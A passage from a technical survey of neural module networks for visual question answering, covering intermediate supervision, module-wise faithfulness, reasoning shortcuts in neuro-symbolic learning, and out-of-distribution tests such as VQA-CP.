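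The choice of features made a larger difference. Aissa and colleagues repeated the training with features from separate language and vision models. The word features came from either fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, or BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence.

| Features | Hard matching | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| fastText and detector | 49.5% | 51.1% |
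| BERT and detector | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| LXMERT | 63.0% | 63.2% |

With LXMERT, the score was about 12 points higher than with the better of the two alternatives. LXMERT had already learned to answer questions about images, so some of this gain may come from reasoning it does before the first module runs.

All these scores depend on gold programs. Using them probably made little difference on GQA, where Aissa and colleagues report that their own generator produces nearly perfect programs, but the scores don't show how the system would handle questions that people write. They also tested on the version of GQA without balanced answers, so the scores are not comparable with LXMERT's 60.3%. They do not report an out-of-distribution score.

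The evidence Aissa and colleagues give for transparency is three pictured examples. In one, the first step finds a skateboard, and the next step, which looks for white things, moves to a white building because the skateboard is not white. They present this as a traceable decision, but a filter should only keep or drop the objects it receives, and the building was not among them. The picture marks whichever box has the highest weight, so the step may still have worked as intended if that weight was close to zero.

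### Easier questions first

Curriculum learning starts with easy examples and adds harder ones later. Mao and colleagues had needed it to train NS-CL's concepts and generator together. Aissa and colleagues used it mainly to reduce the computation needed for training. They measured difficulty by the number of objects in the question, from one to four, and used program length only to order the questions within each level. In each round, they trained the executor on a million examples drawn from GQA's 14 million unbalanced training questions. From the second round on, a fifth of each sample came from earlier rounds, so that the modules did not forget the simpler questions.

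The sampling also favored questions whose answer modules were rare. This gave 64.2% after four rounds, compared with 63.5% when it favored questions on which the modules had made large errors. All the curriculum runs in the table use sampling by answer module.

| Training | Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum by number of objects | 4 million | 64.2% |
| Same, also ordered by program length | 12 million | 65.5% |
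| By number of objects, after two random rounds | 5 million | 67.0% |
| Same, with each level repeated | 7 million | 68.1% |
| Random samples, no curriculum | 12 million | 69.4% |
| Balanced questions, no curriculum | 70 million | 67.8% |
| All questions, no curriculum | 126 million | 70.2% |

The best curriculum came within about two points of the accuracy reached with all the questions, using an eighteenth as much training. Most of that reduction does not require a curriculum, since random samples did better than the curriculum with less than twice as many examples. Aissa and colleagues did not report the accuracy of random sampling after 7 million examples, which would show whether the order of the questions helped. Ordering by program length added 1.3 points but tripled the amount of training.

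Teacher forcing helped within the later set of experiments, but Aissa and colleagues' most accurate system did not use it. As the table shows, that earlier system scored 67.8%, while the later system with teacher forcing scored 63.2% on the same test questions. Both were trained on balanced questions and had the same kind of features, 32 modules and intermediate losses. Aissa and colleagues do not explain the difference.

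### Better labels for each step

Intermediate supervision with poor labels can also train a module to produce the wrong output. Chen and colleagues make labels for their Meta Module Network by running the gold program on the gold scene graph and recording each step's result. If a step returns several objects, they keep only the first. They compute the IoU between that object's box and every detected box, divide each value by the total so that the values sum to one, and train the module to reproduce these weights.

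In 2024, Liu, Peng and colleagues identified two faults in these labels in *Detection-Based Intermediate Supervision For Visual Question Answering*. One concerns steps that should return several objects. For a question about which side of the left-hand pillow a little dog is on, the first step should select all the pillows, and the second should keep the one on the left. But Chen and colleagues' label for the first step contains only the leftmost pillow, so it trains "select" to pick out the left-hand pillow, which is the next module's task.

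The other fault comes from overlapping boxes. Suppose a napkin lies on a desk, and its true box has an IoU of 0.6 with the detected napkin, 0.2 with a laptop, and 0.1 each with the desk and a cup. The label then puts 40% of the module's target weight on objects other than the napkin. Liu and colleagues suspect that this also draws attention to large boxes, which overlap with more of their neighbors.

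Their method keeps every correct object and trains each step to write out the boxes. They divide the image's coordinates into numbered bins, so that four numbers describe a box, and a list of boxes becomes a sequence with a separator between them. A small transformer reads the state of a program step and predicts this sequence one number at a time. The same decoder can write "true", "false" or an answer in words, so one kind of loss covers every type of step:

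L = L_VQA + α L_DIS

L_VQA is the loss on the final answer and L_DIS is the loss on the sequences. The decoder is not needed to answer a question, so it can be removed after training.

On GQA's test-dev questions, accuracy rose from 58.75% without the sequence loss to 59.97% with α set to 0.5. Adding the objects' names to the sequences lowered accuracy slightly, to 59.85% or 59.40% depending on their position, perhaps because the model then gave too much weight to the intermediate results. On the official test set, the full system scored 61.31%, compared with 60.83% for the Meta Module Network and 60.33% for LXMERT.

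The gains in consistency were larger. GQA-Sub extends GQA with simpler sub-questions to test whether a system's answers to a question and to its parts are consistent. Without training on the sub-questions, Liu and colleagues' system beat the Meta Module Network by 6.2, 9.6 and 14.9 points on three measures of consistency. Better labels for the steps may therefore improve a system in ways that its accuracy on whole questions barely reflects.

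### Training without scene annotations

All these labels come from scene graphs. GQA provides scene graphs only for its training and validation images, and VQA v2 and NLVR2 have none. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes standard VQA datasets as giving final answers without verified intermediate states. Its method generates questions from visual facts that it has already checked, so each question comes with a correct intermediate state. But it takes those facts from annotated images, so it needs annotation too.

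One option is to train the modules on a dataset that has labels for their outputs, then use them on one that doesn't. To make the modules' outputs more faithful to the modules' names, Subramanian and colleagues trained "find" and "filter" on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?" before training on NLVR2. They labeled a detected box as correct if its IoU with a true box was above 0.75 and as wrong if it was below 0.25.

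Another is to start with modules that already work. In visual programming, a language model writes a program that calls pretrained vision models. Ordinary execution keeps only the most probable output of each model, which blocks the gradient. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, keep all the probabilities instead. If a program finds an object and then asks a question about it, the probability of answer j is

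P(j) = Σₖ P(j | box k) P(box k)

and the logical steps combine such probabilities. For "or", the rule is

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B))

One of their examples is "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" Before training, the vision model gave a probability of 0.30 that the laptop was plastic, so ordinary execution recorded "no". If the probability for the chair were 0.20, the formula would give 0.44 for the whole question. Training on the correct answer, "yes", raises the probability for the laptop, which reached 0.99. But it also raises the probability for the chair, whatever the chair is made of, so the problem of assigning credit remains. The problem is less severe here because the vision models are already fairly good at recognizing plastic before training.

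With answers as the only supervision, Wan and colleagues raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. Their curriculum began with programs that call a vision model once and ended with programs that call one four times. Training on all the programs together raised accuracy less, to 53.3% and 79.3%. When the researchers deliberately corrupted half of the training programs, accuracy on GQA still reached 53.6%.

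*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) generates programs for GQA, runs them, and keeps those that give the right answer as training examples. This replaces annotation of the reasoning steps, but it also keeps programs that reach the right answer by luck.

*No Labels, No Problem* trains an object detector without even the answers. Its system lowers the detector's confidence threshold so that it proposes too many boxes. A vision-language model then removes the wrong ones by checking all the boxes together on the whole image, then checking each box separately, and finally deleting duplicates. The remaining boxes become training data for the detector. The method produced 30,826 labeled boxes on 7,373 images without human annotators.

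With the same programs, the retrained detector raised accuracy on GQA from 57.6% to 64.4%, and on the counting benchmark CountBenchQA from 67.6% to 75.9%. In a manual check of 100 samples, the labels scored only 75% on a measure that counts both wrong and missing boxes as errors, up from 45% after the first stage. The system also trains the language model that writes its programs, using another language model to judge the plans and code. On GQA, this training alone raised accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.6%.

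## Whether the intermediate outputs explain the answer

The argument for transparency is that a person can read an NMN's program, look at the output of each step, and find the step that caused a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues give an example from NLVR2 in which their visual program answered "True" although neither photograph contained popsicles. The outputs of the first two steps were right, but at the third and fourth the vision model had answered "yes" when asked whether the left and right images featured popsicles. The program was correct, so only the vision model needed correcting. After further training, the vision model answered "no" at both steps and the final answer became "False".

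Each step in that program asks a pretrained model a question in plain English. In an NMN trained on final answers, the argument also depends on each module performing the operation it is named for. The picture with two black dogs and a white one can again serve as an example, with the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])).

| Step | Output that the name implies | Output if "find" also selects by color |
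|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | all three dogs | the two black dogs |
| filter[black] | the two black dogs | the two black dogs |
| count | 2 | 2 |

Both systems give the right answer, but anyone who trusts the second system's "find" step will conclude that the picture contains only two dogs. The merged step also makes errors harder to locate. If the second system misses a black poodle in another picture, a reader can't tell whether it failed to recognize the dog or the color, because one module handles both.

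Some questions would expose the fault, such as Subramanian and colleagues' example "All the dogs are black", whose program compares count(find[dogs]) with count(filter[black](find[dogs])). With the merged "find", both counts are 2, so the system wrongly judges the sentence true. Only measuring the modules' outputs can show whether real training data contain enough such sentences to correct "find".

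### Comparing module outputs with the picture

Subramanian and colleagues measured this in 2020. They introduced the term "module-wise faithfulness" for how closely each module's output matches what a module of that name should compute. Earlier researchers had mostly judged this from a few pictured examples.

The visual NMN was trained on 26,311 NLVR2 examples. It received the gold program for every sentence, including the words each module should attend to, so no error could come from the parser. For 536 other examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each "find", "filter", "with-relation" and "relocate" step should return.

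The scoring works as follows:

1. A module selects a detected box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5.
2. A detected box and an expert's box match if their IoU is above 0.5.
3. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an expert's box.
4. Recall is the share of the experts' boxes that match a selected box.
5. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

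Suppose an expert marks three dogs and "find" selects four boxes, two on the first dog, one on the second and one on a cushion. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.71. The merged "find" in the table above would score higher, with an F1 of 0.80, because it selects only dogs and misses one of the three. A clean merger of two steps therefore lowers F1 only slightly, and a very low score means there is a more serious fault than this.

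| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no program | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| NMN with Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| NMN with Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| NMN with Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Same, with decontextualized words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Same, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
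| Same, with both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Highest possible score | – | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The highest possible F1 is below 1 because the object detector does not propose a suitable box for everything the experts marked. Each score is an average over examples, so the F1 column cannot be calculated from the precision and recall columns. For the Layer-count system, average F1 is far below both average precision and average recall, so precision and recall were rarely high on the same example.

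The Layer-count system came within half a point of LXMERT's accuracy, but its intermediate outputs had little to do with the names of its steps. The most faithful system was 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count, with an F1 about four times as high. That F1 was still only about half the maximum, even though the system was given correct programs.

The scores depend on the scoring method. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, the Layer-count system scored 0.11 and the most faithful one 0.38. When they averaged over every occurrence of a module, the two systems scored 0.39 and 0.55. When they stopped penalizing selected boxes that partly overlapped a correct one, the scores were 0.25 and 0.62. The two systems ranked in the same order each time, but a score of 0.47 does not mean that 47% of the steps were right.

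The scores also varied greatly between objects. "Find" averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. "Relocate" scored 0.21 in the most faithful system, lower than its 0.27 with Layer-count. This module often has to pick out small things such as tongues and spots, and the boxes that experts drew for it covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for "find".

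Some of the error comes from the test itself. Water and grass are hard to mark with a box, and some gold programs are needlessly complicated. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue extended, the program finds the brown dog, finds it again to locate its tongue, and then relates the two results. Such programs train modules on odd versions of their tasks.

### How modules take over each other's work

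Layer-count is a "count" module powerful enough to do the work of earlier modules. It multiplies each box's features by the box's probability, adds up the results, and passes the sum through further layers that output a number. LXMERT has already added information from the sentence to these features, so they can indicate how many dogs are black even if the probabilities are poor. In one published example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three.

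Sum-count only adds up the probabilities, while Graph-count is a small module that also discounts overlapping and improbable boxes. Neither module uses image features. Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Information can also leak into the program through the word vectors. In the gold program, find[llamas] takes only the word "llamas" as its argument, but LXMERT computes the vector for that word from the whole sentence. For a sentence about llamas eating, "find" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating and these were not. Similarly, in a sentence about black dogs, the vector for "dogs" can carry the word "black", so "find" may select only the black dogs before "filter" is applied.

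To fix this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word except those the module should attend to, and only then had LXMERT compute its vectors. "Find" then selected the llamas. Using these decontextualized words raised F1 by 0.05 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. LXMERT learned from whole sentences, so it may handle isolated words poorly.

Pretraining "find" and "filter" on labeled GQA boxes raised F1 by 0.08 without reducing accuracy. The two changes together raised F1 by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that "find" can learn from labeled dogs what a dog is, separately from its color, only if the module's input doesn't also mention the color.

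The researchers found similar problems in an NMN that answers questions about text. They used DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and marked the correct output of each module for 215 questions. Extra supervision for the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the faithfulness score, which here measures error, from 11.2 to 6.5. The answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

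Adding a very powerful module made the text system less faithful, and so did removing necessary ones. In a system trained without gold programs, an "extract-answer" module, which takes the answer directly from the paragraph, raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the error was 8.4. Without a module that takes the maximum, the program for the longest touchdown is just find[touchdown], so "find" has to identify the longest one.

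Subramanian and colleagues found that systems whose modules did their own jobs more faithfully did not generalize better to new programs on NLVR2, and the least faithful system tended to do best. They ran three tests. In the first, they trained on programs of up to seven modules and tested on longer ones. In the second, they trained on programs with at most one "filter" and tested on programs with two or more. In the third, "filter" and "with-relation" never appeared together in training programs but did in test programs.

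The text experiment had the opposite result. The system trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then answered questions about minimums and "less than". Module supervision raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. That supervision teaches the system to find the right numbers, which both kinds of question require, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of new question. On photographs, even the most faithful system was far from faithful, so the experiment cannot show how fully faithful modules would perform.

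### What people learn from watching the steps

A module's output can match the picture without helping anyone understand the system. In a 2018 study of Stack-NMN and MAC, Hu and colleagues separately tested whether modular structure makes people feel that they understand a system and whether it helps them correctly predict what the system will do. People rated Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC, but seeing its steps barely helped them predict its mistakes.

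People rating clarity saw the image regions and question words that each step attended to, along with the final answer. Hu and colleagues concluded that their system was more interpretable on both measures. The clarity ratings support this, but the margins of error for the predictions overlap.

The clarity ratings also confound modular structure with the number of steps. MAC took 12 steps for every question, more than Stack-NMN used on average, and a longer sequence is harder to follow.

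The version with expert layouts is the most puzzling case, because people found it clearest but predicted it no better than chance. It put over 99.99% of the weight on one module at each step, so the modules shown were almost exactly the ones that ran, and a hidden mixture of modules can't have misled people. Either the modules were not doing what their names suggested, or people could not tell from the attention maps when a step had failed. The study did not compare the maps with correct outputs, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

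MAC was also more accurate on CLEVR than either version of Stack-NMN. Hu and colleagues saw this as a sign of a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability. TbD-net avoided that trade-off on CLEVR, but it needed gold programs.

*Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2025) combines human ratings with box matching to evaluate a language model that also processes images. The model writes a series of sub-tasks for a GQA question, with boxes for the objects involved. The evaluation scores the boxes by IoU, precision and recall, and people judge the quality and consistency of the steps.

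### Why answers may not determine the concepts

More training on answers does not always correct a faulty module. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) explain why this happens in neuro-symbolic predictors, which, like NS-CL, apply given rules to concepts that a neural network predicts from an image. These predictors can learn reasoning shortcuts, in which the learned concepts fit the training answers as well as possible but differ from the true ones.

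A system that takes an ordinary shortcut skips the reasoning, whereas one that takes a reasoning shortcut follows the rules correctly but applies them to the wrong concepts. Reasoning shortcuts can occur even if the training data are complete and unbiased.

In their driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the only training signal is whether it should have stopped. Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa.

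| Pedestrian | Red light | Correct action | Action with the concepts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go |
| no | yes | stop | stop |
| yes | no | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | stop | stop |

The table covers every possible situation, so more data of this kind cannot reveal the swap. But the explanations are still wrong. When a pedestrian crosses on a green light, the system reports that it stopped for a red light. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road.

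Marconato and colleagues also show how to count such errors. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into an answer. In the simplest case, where each true combination always produces the same report, the number of reasoning shortcuts is

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct assignment. For the car, "no pedestrian, no red light" must map to itself because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three that lead to "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that fit every answer, and 26 of them are wrong. If the rule gave a different answer for each of the four combinations, only the correct assignment would fit.

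"Find" and "filter" can have the same problem. If the training answers depend only on whether a box contains a black dog, "find" could pick out black things and "filter" could keep the dogs. In an NMN, however, the later modules may also be learned. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for cases where wrong concepts, wrong learned rules, or both lead to correct answers. They report that these can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Layer-count's correct answer from meaningless probabilities looks like a joint reasoning shortcut, although the theory was not developed for NMNs.

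The 2023 experiments show that networks learn such concepts in practice. In one, Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add two handwritten digits, using only the sums as labels. The digits in each training pair were both even or both odd, and the training set covered 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One system reached an F1 of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

They also used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts such as obstacles and traffic lights. A system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training it on concept labels too raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. As with the visual NMN, the intermediate outputs improved while the answers got slightly worse.

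### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

A remedy works if it rules out wrong assignments that the answers alone would allow. For example, a system that learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the system has to read 5 as 5, which determines the other three digits. More data helps here because the new sums add new combinations, but it can't help the car, whose training data already contain every combination.

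Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview compares other remedies, including these:

| Remedy | What it rules out | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | concepts that contradict the labels | may need labels for every combination |
| Add rules | swaps that break a new rule, such as "a light is never both red and green" | plain addition leaves no rule to add |
| Train on several tasks | concepts that work for only one task | needs answers for every task |
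| Give a few labeled examples of each concept | concepts that don't resemble the examples | needs concepts that look distinct |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | merging different things into one concept | allows swaps, and is hard for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | mixing up the concepts of different objects | needs a way to isolate the objects |

A few labeled examples can help a lot when the concepts look distinct. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that nine pairs of digits sum to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, so the answer alone can't show which pair is correct. One labeled image of each digit resolves the ambiguity. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also uses such examples, called prototypes, to counter reasoning shortcuts. According to the overview, both prototypes and full concept labels prevented all reasoning shortcuts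 in tests on digits and CLEVR images, but neither prevented all of them on BDD-OIA.

Processing objects separately worked very well in the 2023 experiments when the training data contained every combination. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system to add digits and found reasoning shortcuts in 83% to 100% of 30 near-perfect runs of each type. They found none when the network processed each digit separately. But systems trained only on even or odd pairs still learned the wrong digits, even though they processed them separately. No other remedy reliably fixed this on its own. Combining reconstruction, some concept labels and a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits raised the concept score from 0.1 to 96.2 in one type of system, but only to 47.2 in another.

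In a small test with three pairs of digits, training on both sums and products gave all three types concept scores of at least 98. The scores were about zero with sums alone and ranged from 38 to 78 with products alone.

An NMN gets some of this benefit automatically, because its questions act as different tasks that share modules. But few programs involve safety pins, so the training answers constrain the output for safety pins much less. This could explain the very low faithfulness score for safety pins, but so could a shortage of pictures of them.

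Researchers can also check for reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules and answers allow exactly one assignment of concepts, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only constraints are that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 add up to 3, then swapping 0 and 3 while leaving 1 and 2 unchanged still satisfies both.

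To check learned concepts without labelling them, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks to high accuracy on the answers and comparing the concepts they output. If the networks differ on a concept, training on the answers was not enough to determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong concept. A method called bears extends this idea with an ensemble of 5 to 10 networks, trained to differ from one another. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence where they differ, so the user can see which concepts not to trust and which to label first.

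### Faithfulness tests of 2025 and 2026

More recent tests examine vision-language models that use tools, for example to crop part of an image and look at it more closely. *CodeV* (2025) checks whether the crops contain the object the question is about. It reports that recent systems often answer correctly after irrelevant crops, because they can guess from cues in the text such as the answer options.

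*FaithEyes* (2026) identifies a cause in how such models are trained. Many methods give a bonus whenever the model calls a tool and answers correctly, whether or not the resulting image helped. Like end-task supervision of an NMN, this bonus is the same for useful and useless steps, and it mainly increases the number of tool calls.

A crop can show the right object and still have no effect on the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) therefore separates the influence of what the tool returns from the direct influence of the original image and question. It concludes that in many runs the tool's output did not causally contribute to the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies a similar causal test to language models that write a checklist, rubric or query before making a decision. The researchers edit this intermediate text so that a different decision becomes correct, and check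 whether the model changes its decision.

Causal tests and box matching detect different faults. A "find" module that returns only black dogs can pass a causal test, because removing a dog from its output changes the count. A "find" module that correctly returns all three dogs would pass box matching even if a later module ignored its output. The steps of an NMN explain its answer only if they pass both tests.

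The program may not match the question either. *GeoScope* (2026) examined programs generated for questions about very large aerial and satellite images. The researchers judged by hand, without looking at the answer, whether each program expressed everything in the question. Only 27 of 60 programs for one set of counting questions passed. Of the 33 that failed, 16 left out a place, for example by reducing "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right", and 10 added a relation that the question did not mention.

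The system correctly answered 41% of the counting questions that had acceptable programs and 42% of those that had faulty ones. For questions about pairs of objects, the figures were 44% and 38%. These samples are small, but the researchers also replaced the generated programs with hand-written ones on 30 test questions for each of three tasks. The number of correct answers stayed the same on two tasks and rose from 11 to 13 on the third.

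## Reliance on answer frequencies in the training data

A system can rely on shortcuts even if each of its steps looks right, so the claim that NMNs depend less on shortcuts must be tested separately. Modular systems have been tested on two out-of-distribution benchmarks that use photographs, VQA-CP and GQA-OOD, and neither result gives the claim much support. On VQA-CP, the 2015 NMN kept more of its accuracy than one integrated model and less than another. On GQA-OOD, a later modular system had about the same accuracy gap between common and rare answers as LXMERT.

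### How VQA-CP changes the answers

VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", is a re-division of existing VQA data. Agrawal and colleagues made one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2:

1. They pooled the training and validation questions, because the answers to the official test questions are not public.
2. They grouped questions that begin with the same few words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group.
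3. They assigned each whole group to either training or test, and chose the training groups so that they covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible.
4. When the test set held about a third of the data, they put all the remaining groups in the training set.

If the training set has "what color is the" questions with the answer "white", the test set has none, though "white" can still be the answer to test questions that begin differently. In the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of test answers, so unfamiliar words can't explain most failures. But answer frequencies differ between the two sets. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

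A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. The VQA-CP v2 score is above zero only because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and an answer that only one or two of them gave still earns partial credit.

### An NMN and two integrated models

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several systems on each dataset. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) uses the question to attend to the image in several rounds. Multimodal Compact Bilinear pooling (MCB), which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, combines question and image features in a more elaborate way. Both are integrated models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

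| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 | 37% |
| LSTM with image features | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 | 38% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 | 48% |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 | 53% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 | 61% |

The NMN overtook SAN on VQA-CP, but on the version made from VQA v2, MCB lost the fewest points and kept the largest share of its accuracy. The comparison is closer on the version made from VQA v1. MCB kept 56% of its accuracy there, the NMN 54% and SAN 48%, but the NMN lost slightly fewer points than MCB (25.2 against 26.6).

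These differences may not come from the architectures. MCB used features from ResNet-152, a stronger image network than the VGG network in the original NMN. Scores also depend heavily on implementation. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, retrained SAN and reported 62.8% on VQA v2 and 40.7% on VQA-CP v2. SAN's VQA-CP score was almost 16 points higher than in the earlier tests, where SAN and the NMN differed by only 2.5 points. An NMN with equally modern features and training might have improved as much.

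### Scoring well without the image

The overall score on VQA-CP is also a poor measure of whether a system uses the image. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that the re-division roughly reverses the answer frequencies for each question type. A system can take advantage of this by preferring answers that were rare in training. To demonstrate the problem, they built one that looks only at the first few words of the question and draws its answer at random, with

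P(answer) ∝ 1 / (frequency of that answer for this question type in training)

Suppose that 90% of the training answers for one question type are "no" and 10% are "yes", and that the test reverses these figures. The system then answers "yes" 90% of the time and has an 82% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On the actual test, it scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, 49.3% on questions about numbers, and almost zero on the rest. It never processed an image, but its overall score of 31.8% was more than four points higher than the NMN's.

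Teney and colleagues found that most methods designed for VQA-CP exploit the reversal of answer frequencies between the training and test sets, on purpose or by accident, although nobody would use a system that relies on it. One reason is that VQA-CP has no validation set, so many researchers chose their settings by checking accuracy on the test set. This favors any setting that happens to reverse the training frequencies.

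The usual check on ordinary data understates how much accuracy a method loses by reversing answer frequencies. To test whether a method that does well on VQA-CP still works when the frequencies have not changed, researchers retrain it on VQA v2 and report that score. But the answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so reversing their frequencies does less damage. Teney and colleagues showed this with a simple method that paired training questions with random images and penalized the system for giving the right answer to these mismatched pairs. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.8% to 55.4%. After retraining on VQA v2, the method appeared to lose only 2.7 points, but the original trained system lost 10.5 points on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set.

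They recommend that researchers always hold out such questions, and that they compare systems only on questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number. Random guessing hardly ever works on these because there are so many possible answers. The scores that Agrawal and colleagues published for the NMN include this category:

| System | VQA v2, other questions | VQA-CP v2, other questions | Share kept |
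|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 27.20% | 7.11% | 26% |
| LSTM with image features | 39.85% | 14.41% | 36% |
| SAN | 43.80% | 21.74% | 50% |
| NMN | 39.93% | 25.72% | 64% |
| MCB | 51.76% | 40.57% | 78% |

The systems rank in the same order as before, but the gaps are wider. The NMN and the LSTM with image features were equally accurate on VQA v2, but the NMN was 11 points more accurate on VQA-CP. This is the best evidence in these results that the NMN's design reduced its dependence on answer frequencies, though the reason may have been attention rather than modules. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the LSTM with image features lost so much accuracy because it lacks attention, which the other systems have.

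On yes/no questions, the NMN scored 38.9%, SAN 38.4% and MCB 41.0%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. All three had therefore learned answer frequencies from the training data that did not hold in the test data.

### The question-only path in the 2015 NMN

Agrawal and colleagues had expected a compositional system to do better and suggested a reason for the NMN's drop, namely the LSTM that reads the whole question alongside the modules. Andreas and colleagues had added this LSTM partly to supply an answer prior. In their 2015 system, the modules and the LSTM each output a probability for every answer, and the final prediction is a weighted geometric average of the two. In simplified form,

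p(y) ∝ p_modules(y)^w × p_LSTM(y)^(1−w)

where the weight w depends on the question and the image. The following invented example shows how the LSTM can overrule the modules. The question is "What color is the dog?", the dog is black, and w is 0.5.

| Answer | Modules | LSTM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| white | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| brown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The modules find the dog and identify its color, but the system answers "white" because most training questions of this type had that answer. A person who inspected only the program and its attention maps would find nothing wrong.

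Andreas and colleagues also tested the modules without the LSTM, on VQA v1. The scores for the LSTM alone come from earlier work.

| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 48.8% |
| Modules only | 69.4% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 42.7% |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 54.8% |

The modules alone did worse in every category than a system that had no access to the image. On yes/no questions, adding them to the LSTM did not improve accuracy, so the question alone could account for the full system's accuracy. On other questions, however, neither part reached 27% by itself and the two together reached 39.3%, so the modules must have contributed information from the image that the LSTM lacked.

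The LSTM contributed grammatical information as well as a prior over answers. The parser turns both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" into what(fly), although the right answers may be "kite" and "kites". Without the LSTM, the modules have no information about which form the question calls for, and the scoring marks the wrong one as an error. The 12-point gap between the modules and the full system therefore includes the benefits of both guessing from the prior and matching the grammar, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

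The experiment also used ordinary test data, where a prior helps. Finding out whether the LSTM caused the drop on VQA-CP would require testing the modules there without it. Agrawal and colleagues tested only the complete system and presented their explanation as a conjecture. That explanation can't fully account for the drop in VQA systems in general, because SAN, which has no separate part that predicts answers from the question alone, lost more accuracy than the NMN.

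A related experiment shows that an LSTM in the wrong place can make a system rely on answer frequencies. Agrawal and colleagues designed Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA) to resist this reliance. GVQA has several specialized parts but is not an NMN, because it always connects them in one of two fixed ways. For "What color is the dog?", one part recognizes concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry" in the image region showing the dog. Another part determines from the question that the answer should be a color, and a third picks "black". For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a simple rule extracts the word "shorts", and the system checks whether it has recognized shorts in the image.

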